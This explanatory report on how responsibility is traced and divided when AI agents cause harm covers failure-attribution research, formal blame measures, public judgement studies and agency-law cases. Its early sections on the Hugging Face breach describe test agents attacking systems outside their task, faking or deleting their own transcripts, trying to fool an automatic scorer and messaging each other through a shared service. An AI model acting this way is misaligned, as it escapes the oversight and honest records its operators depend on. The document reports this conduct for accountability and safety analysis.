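In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of their own activity (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained small faked passages. Logs should therefore go straight to storage that the agent can't write to.

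Shared credentials were a problem here too, because they make it hard to tell agents apart in the logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of the company's test agents used the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages.

The records needed to trace an action can also be split between companies. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI held the records of the model's proposals and context. Nobody connected these to the events at Hugging Face until OpenAI investigated suspicious activity on its own systems and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July.

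Even complete logs of actions don't show why the model chose them. METR could investigate this because the agents wrote out their reasoning before acting. It found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so they hadn't simply mistaken Hugging Face for part of the test. Written reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but a model may still act on something it never wrote down. These agents also believed a grader would read their transcripts, which could have influenced what they wrote.

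### Components that each pass their own audit

Sometimes an investigator can examine every component and find nothing wrong. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that uses several add-on skills. Each skill has passed a safety review, yet the agent breaks regulations when it uses them together. To invent an example, one skill might summarise a clinic's patient files and another publish its weekly newsletter. If the agent put a patient's diagnosis in the newsletter, each supplier could still truthfully say that its skill had worked properly.

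Hu and colleagues propose *provenance*, a continuous record of what each component contributed to an outcome and who supplied it. An investigator could use it to compare the chance of harm with and without a given component. In the newsletter example, removing either the file skill or the publishing skill and rerunning the task would prevent the disclosure. The cause is therefore the combination, and the investigator should ask who put the two skills together. The record should also show what each supplier could have foreseen, and be available quickly enough for someone to stop the agent before it does harm.

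They also want developers to test every combination of components that might run together before deployment. This would be difficult for a large agent, because twenty skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a combination may cause harm only with particular data. Limiting which skills can share data would probably take less work than testing every combination.

Hu and colleagues trained monitors to recognise failing runs before they ended, and on four benchmarks the monitors did much better than random guessing. On one benchmark of web tasks, runs with a badly aimed search had an estimated 51% risk of failure. Hu and colleagues attribute such searches to the skill developer's failure to specify what the skill should retrieve. But the results show only that runs with these searches often fail. The model could have chosen the wrong search terms even with a good skill. To find out,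 someone would have to change either the model or the skill and run the task again.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this recording is expensive and favours large companies. They reply that lack of trust holds back agents more than cost does, as it has with self-driving cars. That may be true for hospitals and banks, but a three-person firm would still have to pay for the records. They also overstate their case when they call provenance the "only viable basis" for making responsibility workable, because at PocketOS people identified the main causes without such a system. Hu and colleagues also cite a review in which more than 90% of the popular skills on one marketplace failed a security check, so ordinary faults in single components remain a large part of the problem.

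### Using a model to find the fault

Reading agents' logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents, each with its own role, work on a question together. A failure here is a wrong answer, not necessarily a harmful action.

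They define the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the run *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let *τ*^(*i*,*t*) be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected. That mistake is *decisive* if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*^(*i*,*t*)) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts labelled the failures by hand, which took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

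GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best for identifying the step, at 14.2%. Random guessing would get about 21% and 12%, averaged over the benchmark's two groups of logs. GPT-4o was therefore much better than chance at identifying the agent but only slightly better at identifying the step.

Results had improved a good deal by October 2026. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also used GPT-4o but gave it a procedure. The model starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the steps that supplied the information, looking for where an error entered. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying without progress. Finally, it considers up to four possible causes and judges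 whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked newer models.

| Who&When logs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Liao and colleagues' procedure | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Short | GPT-5.6 Terra, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 65.1% | 52.4% |
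| Long | Liao and colleagues' procedure | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Long | Claude Opus 5, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Long | Claude Opus 4.8, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 78.6% | 39.3% |

The two studies used different selections of logs, so small differences between their results mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of 28 logs. If that is the correct size, Opus 4.8's lead at naming the step comes from a single log.

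Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the fault than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, and on short logs it located the failing step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were correct at most 14.3% of the time. Such a classifier requires access to the model's internals, which a deployer renting a model from another company usually lacks.

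Naagarajan and Streif give a reason for caution about all such scores. On their data, a rule that always blamed the last step, without reading anything, was right between 67% and 96% of the time. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and the labelling convention assigned the fault to the last step. When they replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. Several published systems still do well by that measure on other data.

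A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong evidence. In tests reported in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60% of long logs but the right step in only 7%. The paper concludes that such a judge often "blames the right agent for the wrong reason". An engineer might still use the verdict to decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for blaming the agent's supplier.

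Researchers also disagree somewhat about the right answer. Suppose a research agent invents a figure and a checking agent fails to notice. Who&When would blame the research agent because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent because the run could still have been saved until the check failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has a single cause, and reports that models perform well when the test accepts several human perspectives. Rejecting that assumption seems right, since a company that wants to prevent a repeat should probably fix both agents. Deciding which agent deserves more of the blame requires a judgment about their duties, which can't be read from a log.

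### Telling the model's fault from the harness's

Naming an agent and a step still doesn't show whether the model or something around it was at fault. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, suggest changing the prompts, roles and rules around the model. If the behaviour persists, it probably comes from the model, and if it changes, the surroundings are the more likely source. Their paper reports no experiments, so the method's accuracy is still unknown.

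Used alone, this test can lead investigators to overlook the model's part in the harm. OpenAI's measurement, described earlier, showed that its models attacked out-of-scope systems far less often under the harness and system prompt of its commercial products. By this test, the research set-up caused the attacks. But showing that a harness restrains a tendency doesn't show where the tendency came from. Investigators should also keep the harness fixed and swap the model. If a second model behaves well in the same set-up, the first model contributed to the harm too.

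### Two reports on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI and METR both published reports on the breach on 26 August 2026. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws and were supposed to work separately and offline. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through the package service, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's report traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other in the same service. An internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to a test run using the service this way, and staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service, and took it offline. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the compromise of Hugging Face began four days later.

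The table sorts the causes in the two reports by the part of the system they belong to.

| Cause | Part of the system | Who reported it, and their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tried to cheat on the test and joined an attack they knew was out of scope | Model | Both. METR depends on good relations with AI companies |
| OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products | Harness, by human decision | OpenAI, which benefits if customers believe its products are safer than its test set-up |
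| The package service had unknown flaws and let agents leave messages for each other | Tool | Both. The flaws shift some attention to the service's supplier |
| Agents shared a credential, and network controls failed to keep them offline | Environment | OpenAI, against its own interest |
| Some of the test tasks were impossible | Human error in designing the test | METR, which had no obvious stake in the test |
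| Staff let a run continue after the June alert | Human decision | OpenAI, against its own interest |

Several of these components worked as their designers intended. The shared credential let agents install packages, the missing safeguards made the test more informative, and persistence helps a model with ordinary tasks. To that extent, the breach supports Hu and colleagues' argument about combinations. But the package service also had its own flaws, and agents attacked a company they knew was outside their task. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

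The two reports differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI's report says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They could already produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better wouldn't have stopped agents that could already produce them.

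METR's independence was real but limited. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. There were too many long transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting choices.

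The most important limit of METR's analysis was its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. Either way, the analysis did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's handling of its own investigation, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

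The evidence about human decisions therefore comes almost entirely from the company that made them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Such admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but they are still selective. An outsider would want to know who decided to resume the tests on 7 July and what that person knew about the messages.

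Tracing a harmful action to the model also leaves open whether the way people trained it contributed. OpenAI says the research agents that created a new message system in July had trained while an earlier one was available. Training may have rewarded them for using that earlier system. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. If training did reinforce it, part of what the table assigns to the model belongs under human decisions.

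### Breaches at other companies

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) attributes Anthropic's breaches to misconfigured evaluations. If so, the environment was at least part of the cause.

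A company has an interest in finding that a misconfigured boundary caused the harm, since a wrong setting is easier to fix, and less alarming to customers, than a model that attacks strangers. The finding may still be correct, but it explains only how the model could reach a real organisation, not why it attacked one. A model that mistook the organisation for part of the exercise made a different error from one that identified it as real and carried on. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the context the model had at the time, including any instructions about the test's limits.

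## Ways of dividing responsibility among several parts

Even when every part that contributed to a harmful action is known, someone still has to decide how much responsibility each should bear. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and a hypothetical case makes them easier to compare.

A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for £3,000 arrives, but the model misreads it as £30,000 and proposes paying that. The policy check blocks only payments above £50,000, so it lets this one through. A finance manager sees the supplier's name and the amount, and approves the payment. The supplier goes bankrupt before returning the extra £27,000. The company would still have the £27,000 if the model had read the invoice correctly, if the check had been stricter, or if the manager had refused.

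### Degrees of responsibility

Most definitions of causation are all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, point out that this loses a distinction people often want to make. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every vote was a cause of the victory, but each voter seems less responsible than if the result had been 6–5. They therefore give each cause a degree of responsibility:

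degree = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause. In a 6–5 vote, any winning voter could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before one voter could change the result, so the degree is 1/6. Anything that wasn't a cause has a degree of 0.

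In the payment case, the model, the policy check and the manager could each have stopped the payment, so *k* is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1 for each. The degrees can add up to 3 because they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree "does not act like probability at all".

Suppose three reviewers vote on each payment, two approvals are enough, and all three approve. One reviewer would have to switch before another's vote could decide the outcome, so *k* is 1 and each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If one had objected, the other two would each have a degree of 1, even though their own conduct would be the same.

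The degree of responsibility also depends on how much detail the analysis includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the analysis includes only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but if it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's is 0. Similarly, if two copies of an agent both try to pay the same invoice, an investigator needs to know which request the bank carried out.

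The finance manager's degree of responsibility is 1 even if she approves everything the software passes, because her refusal would have stopped this payment. By Douer and Meyer's measure, described earlier, someone who always follows the software has no responsibility. The results are compatible because Douer and Meyer's measure covers a person's influence over many decisions, while the degree covers a single decision.

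### What the manager could have known

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which takes account of what a person believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible, weighted by their probability:

blame = Σ Pr(*s*) × degree(*s*)

A firing squad of ten marksmen illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame. Only one marksman has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

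Suppose the finance manager thought there was a 1 in 200 chance that the amount was wrong. Her degree of blame for the overpayment is then 0.005. But suppose also that the supplier had never charged more than £4,000, and that anyone who checked its earlier invoices would have put the chance of an error at 60%. Her degree of blame is 0.6 if we judge her by what she would have believed after checking.

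The formula can't determine which figure to use. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known, because the danger is well documented. Whether the manager should have looked up the old invoices depends on her duties, how much time she had, and whether she could open them from the approval screen.

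### Shapley shares

A company dividing a £27,000 loss needs shares that add up to one. *Shapley shares*, a method from game theory, always do. The calculation covers every possible order in which the parts could fail, one at a time. In each order, the part whose failure makes the payment possible gets all the responsibility. A part's share is the average of what it gets across all the orders.

The three parts can fail in six orders. The payment requires all three failures, so the last one is always decisive, and each part fails last in two of the six orders. Each part therefore gets a third of the responsibility, or £9,000 of the loss.

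The two methods differ more when the company adds reviewers:

| Who approves | Degree of model and of check | Degree of each approver | Share of model and of check | Share of each approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Three reviewers; all approve, but two would be enough | 1 | 1/2 | 35% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, who must all approve | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

With majority voting, the three reviewers together have a smaller share than the single manager had. If the company requires all three to approve, their combined share rises to 60% and the model's falls to 20%, even though the model made the same mistake. Shapley shares depend heavily on the number of necessary parts. A supplier could change the shares by presenting its one policy check as four separate checks, each of which had to pass. This would raise the supplier's own total and reduce what the model's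 developer pays. The companies would need to agree on what counts as a part before using these shares to divide a bill.

The degree doesn't change when someone splits a necessary part in two, so it is better for finding which parts could have prevented the payment. It also gives a reason to require unanimous approval for the largest payments, because no reviewer can then say the others would have let the payment through anyway. However, requiring unanimity lets one overcautious reviewer block a legitimate payment.

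Neither method measures fault. Suppose a fraudster caused the wrong amount by altering the invoice to mislead the model. With one manager, there are now four necessary contributors, each with a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/4. The fraudster therefore scores the same as the manager, although almost anyone would say that the fraudster deserves most of the blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and they say that moral questions require both. Shapley shares also leave them out.

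### What each part promised and accepted

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) assigns responsibility based on what passes between the parts. It uses Promise Theory, which describes systems whose parts act independently. Each part can make promises only about its own behaviour. A promise can be implicit, as when the shape of a door handle promises that it will open the door.

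His main rule is the *Downstream Principle*. Whoever receives something decides whether to accept it, and so is responsible for accepting it. When someone throws a ball, for example, the catcher, not the thrower, decides whether to catch it.

Burgess applies this to an agent made up of a language model, a wrapper around it, and outside tools. The wrapper, which he calls the AI agent, corresponds to the harness. The model is responsible for accepting a prompt and for its reply, but it only returns text, and the wrapper controls whether that text is acted on, however bad it is. A tool is responsible for the requests its access controls allow, and the wrapper is responsible for accepting what the tool returns. The wrapper therefore has the main responsibility, including protecting the user from harm. Since software can't pay for anything, Burgess gives "ultimate responsibility" to the wrapper's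 owner. The end user has "final responsibility" for choosing to use the whole system.

In the payment case, the harness accepted a wrong amount from the model and turned it into a payment. If the policy check is part of the harness, the harness's owner answers for the check too. Burgess doesn't discuss human approval, but his principle extends to it. The manager could have refused the request, so she answers for accepting it. The harness then acted on her approval, so its owner remains responsible as well.

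The principle works less well when the receiver can't recognise a bad offer. The harness received a properly formed request for £30,000, with nothing to show that the invoice was for £3,000. It could have refused this payment only by refusing every payment. Burgess could reply that the harness's owner chose to connect a fallible model to a bank account without a second check of the invoice. That is a good reply, but it depends on what the owner could have foreseen, not only on who was downstream.

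Burgess also does not explain how to divide the £27,000 between an owner with ultimate responsibility and a user with final responsibility. He accepts that complicated cases will usually end in a compromise rather than a single culprit. Evidence that someone ran an agent under negligent policies could change how the blame is shared.

### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, starts from people's decisions instead of the system's parts. His paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* groups these decisions into five layers, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. The middle column below applies the layers to the payment and adds another invented fact, that the model had misread a similar invoice in the spring and an employee had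 caught the error in time.

| Layer | A decision in the payment case | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | To reward the model for finishing tasks more than for querying odd amounts | The model's developer |
| Training | How many badly scanned invoices to include in the training data | The model's developer |
| Deployment | To set the limit at £50,000 and show the manager only a name and an amount | The company, perhaps with the maker of the harness |
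| Instruction | To tell the agent to pay all of today's invoices | The employee who assigned the task |
| Continuing care | To leave the check unchanged after the error in the spring | Whoever learned of that error |

At each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility under the applicable law. The question about harm includes whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. He doesn't expect this to produce exact percentages.

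The most serious failure behind the payment was probably in continuing care. After the spring, the company knew this kind of error could happen, and comparing each invoice with the supplier's usual charges would have taken little effort. The instruction to pay the day's invoices was ordinary and deserves little or no blame. The developer's responsibility is less clear. Hilbert holds that a developer can be responsible for a known kind of failure even if it couldn't predict the particular output, but someone would still have to show that better training was reasonably possible.

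This scheme doesn't treat approval as a separate layer either. The manager's approval is closest to an instruction, but the decision to rely on her and show her so little information is part of deployment. This is useful because it directs attention to the people who designed her job as well as to her.

Hilbert also says that every AI system starts with goals that a person defines, followed by a chain of deliberate human choices. This is true of the training process but less true of its results, because a model can acquire goals that no one meant to give it. A developer's decision to train a model doesn't make every resulting tendency a deliberate choice, so responsibility for unintended tendencies depends largely on whether they were foreseeable.

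### Where the two accounts disagree

Burgess and Hilbert would both hold the company responsible for the weak policy check. They disagree more about the model's developer. Suppose the developer knew that the model often misplaced decimal points in scanned documents and released it without a warning. Under Hilbert's scheme, the developer could bear much of the responsibility, because it knew of the danger and could have acted. On Burgess's account, the harness still accepted the bad output, and he says attempts to blame the upstream provider are bound to end in frustration and conflict.

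The difference would be smaller if the developer had advertised the model as accurate on invoices, because it would then have broken a promise. Burgess also holds providers responsible for serious bugs. But he says that responsibility for safe use passes to users when they agree to terms and conditions. A developer could therefore reduce its responsibility by promising less, which seems a poor result when it knows about a defect that its customers can't see. Hilbert's scheme avoids this because it gives more weight to what the developer knew than to what it promised.

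Burgess gives the end user final responsibility simply for using the system, whereas Hilbert distinguishes users who deliberately get around the safeguards from users harmed in ordinary use. Hilbert's distinction is fairer to someone whose employer requires them to use the agent.

Hilbert's account is the better guide to fault, but it needs evidence that companies may not want to provide. He proposes that when foreseeable harm occurs, courts could presume a company was careless unless it showed that it took adequate care. Burgess's account needs less evidence about what people knew, and engineers can use it before anything goes wrong. If the harness is held responsible for every amount it accepts, its designer has a good reason to check the amount against a second source.

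### Whom observers blame

The public assigns blame without using any of these methods. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people do this. The first had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each, all recruited online in the UK and the US.

In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. In another version, Henry explicitly orders the hack. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how far it could have foreseen the result, and how likely the losses would have been without it.

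Carro and Lagnado then added a developer to both versions. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to do adequate security tests. In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the developer had found that the system could plan attacks on banks and released it anyway. In the last experiment, they removed the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The table gives the average blame ratings.

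| Story | Henry | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses to hack; developer added | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI chooses to hack; AI in two parts | 28 | Language model 70, tool 79 | Not in the story |
| Henry orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| Henry orders the hack; developer added | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Henry orders the hack; AI in two parts | 93 | Language model 48, tool 50 | Not in the story |

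When the AI chose to hack, adding a developer reduced Henry's blame from 50 to 36. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, which was not statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects judgements of the other human but not of the AI. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because their direct test did not find a significant difference between the two falls. The stories also differed in other ways. In the version with the developer, Henry went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which would normally increase his blame, so the fall is surprising. When Henry had ordered the hack, adding a developer barely changed his blame.

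People also judged humans more harshly than AI systems for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told Henry to make money and he decided to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made that decision. This might be a bias, but it might also reflect a reasonable belief that a person is more capable of knowing better.

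The ratings combine features of both formal methods. Like degrees of responsibility, they don't have to add up to a fixed total. But adding parts reduced Henry's blame, much as it reduces a Shapley share. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) notes that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. The degree doesn't match the ratings well here, since the hack in the basic story needed both Henry's request and the AI's decision, so each has a degree of 1. Participants seem to have cared more about who intended the harm.

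None of the stories included a policy check or a person who approved the hack, so they can't show how the public would judge the finance manager. They also can't show how responsible she would feel, which depends partly on how much choice she has, as the drone experiment found.

### Why popular judgement isn't the final word

These ratings are good evidence of whom people will blame, which matters in practice because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. The ratings can also help test a theory. If most people think that intention and foresight matter to blame, anyone whose method ignores both should explain why, or claim only to measure something else, as Chockler and Halpern do.

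But people's judgements of blame can change even when the relevant facts stay the same. The blame they assigned to Henry fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the AI as two components, although he made the same request and the AI committed the same crime. Explaining how AI agents work can't have made him deserve less blame. A company could exploit this effect by describing its agent as a long list of components, so that no person seems to have done much.

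Observers may also lack the facts that matter most, and a survey of their views can't establish those facts. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought in 2023 against the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They say the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a clinical guide that never determined coverage. If the families are right, much of the blame belongs to the people who kept the tool in use. Under UnitedHealth's account, it matters who made each decision and how far they relied on the guide.

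## How law and contracts assign an agent's acts to companies and users

Each kind of legal claim has its own requirements, so the same facts can make a company liable under one claim but not another. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that the United States still had no federal statute on liability for AI agents in November 2026. Claimants there rely mostly on law that courts developed for human agents, careless businesses and faulty goods.

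| Route | What the claimant must prove | The difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: actual authority | The principal's words or conduct gave the agent good reason to believe it could do this | Software may have no beliefs to examine |
| Agency: apparent authority | The principal led the claimant to believe, reasonably, that the agent had authority | The claimant may not know an agent is involved |
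| Agency: ratification | The principal accepted the act afterwards, knowing the important facts | The principal may never look at what the agent did |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm of a foreseeable kind | Several companies each controlled a part |
| Product liability | The defendant supplied a defective product, and the defect caused injury or property damage | A model can make a mistake without being defective |

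An invented example shows how the routes differ. Maya asks the shopping assistant on her laptop to book a trial yoga class for $15. The studio's booking page has a pre-ticked box for a year's membership. The assistant leaves it ticked, and the studio charges her card $900 and refuses a refund. One company trained the model, another built the assistant around it, and a third runs the booking page.

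### Authority to buy the membership

Agency law determines when one party's acts bind another. An agency relationship arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. This definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, and is quoted by Kolt (2026) in *Governing AI Agents*.

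If Maya's assistant had been a person, the studio could have tried to hold her to the membership by arguing actual authority, apparent authority or ratification. Actual authority would fail because she asked for one class at $15. Apparent authority would be difficult to show because, although Maya gave the assistant her card, the studio saw only an ordinary order and can't have relied on the apparent authority of an agent it didn't know about. A court could find that she had ratified the membership if she then noticed the charge, understood what it was for and attended classes for a month.

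Businesses face the same choice when their software makes a bad offer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive who used AI tools to run a sales site and honoured the wrong prices the tools quoted. That resembles ratification, though he may have wanted only to keep his customers happy.

A court might never reach these questions for software because, according to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it and not as an agent. On that view, Maya bought the membership herself, much as if she had overlooked the box. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, supports the same conclusion, since an "electronic agent" can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. The Act lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's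 automated system if the system gave them no chance to correct the error, but it is unclear whether this covers an error by Maya's own assistant.

Treating an AI agent as a tool can be harsher on the user than agency law would be. The principal of a human agent can sometimes escape a contract by proving that the agent exceeded their authority. A person whose tool malfunctioned cannot make that argument and has to rely on another, such as mistake or unfair sales practices.

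### Why agency law fits software only in part

Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying problems. His example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, how often the agent should report back, and whether it may delegate work. Lawyers have dealt with these questions for centuries, and with the related problems that agents know things their principals don't and may put other interests first.

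A principal can pay a human agent a commission, check the agent's work and sue for disloyalty. Kolt argues that such incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and to support liability. The definition of agency he quotes also requires the agent's consent, and a model that accepts a task hasn't obviously consented to anything.

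Desai and Riedl use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can then build into the system, but they would not apply that law directly to software. Their main example is the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. In Maya's case, the booking company could offer one type of request for a class and another for a membership, and the assistant could have permission to send only the first. This would keep the assistant within its authority without anyone needing to threaten or reward it.

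A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty and must avoid conflicts of interest. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science lacks equivalent duties, and they think developers should train models to meet similar standards. If the studio paid the assistant's maker a commission on memberships, for example, Maya would have good reason to want such a duty. But Desai and Riedl warn that applying the law's idea of a human representative to software could strengthen claims that it has achieved general intelligence or even consciousness.

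This approach seems right for preventing harm, but an API only limits agents that use it. Maya's assistant used the same web page as a human customer, so a separate API for memberships wouldn't have stopped it. An API also doesn't determine who pays when its limits fail, so some form of liability is still necessary.

Agency law is easier to apply when the agent is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates. In 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated to it part of the traditional work of rejecting applicants. Under that theory, the agent is the business itself, which can be sued and can pay. The ruling didn't establish that Workday had discriminated against anyone, or that every software supplier is its customers' agent. A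 spreadsheet company would have a much better defence, since its product doesn't help decide whom to reject.

### Who accessed Amazon's computers

A court may also have to decide whether the user or the supplier performed the act. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the tool broke Amazon's terms of service, disguised its requests as ordinary browsing and continued after several warnings.

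Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. A private claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and that the claimant suffered at least $5,000 in loss. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably succeed and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. Perplexity appealed, and the order never took effect.

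On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court reasoned that because the user was operating the tool, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It rejected Amazon's claim under California's similar statute for the same reason. It was also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent.

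The agent's architecture influenced the result because the court gave weight to where the agent's actions took place. According to Mondaq, Comet sent information about the screen from the user's device to Perplexity, which sent back instructions for the device to carry out. Perplexity's servers did the reasoning but had no direct connection to Amazon's. If Perplexity had run the browser on its own servers, its position would have been weaker, even if the same model had bought the same goods.

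The ruling is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. It also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. The appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the court did not decide who would win the case.

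Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. He also thinks the opinion encourages courts to examine how much a supplier does to help its users. At some still undefined point, the supplier would become the one who acts.

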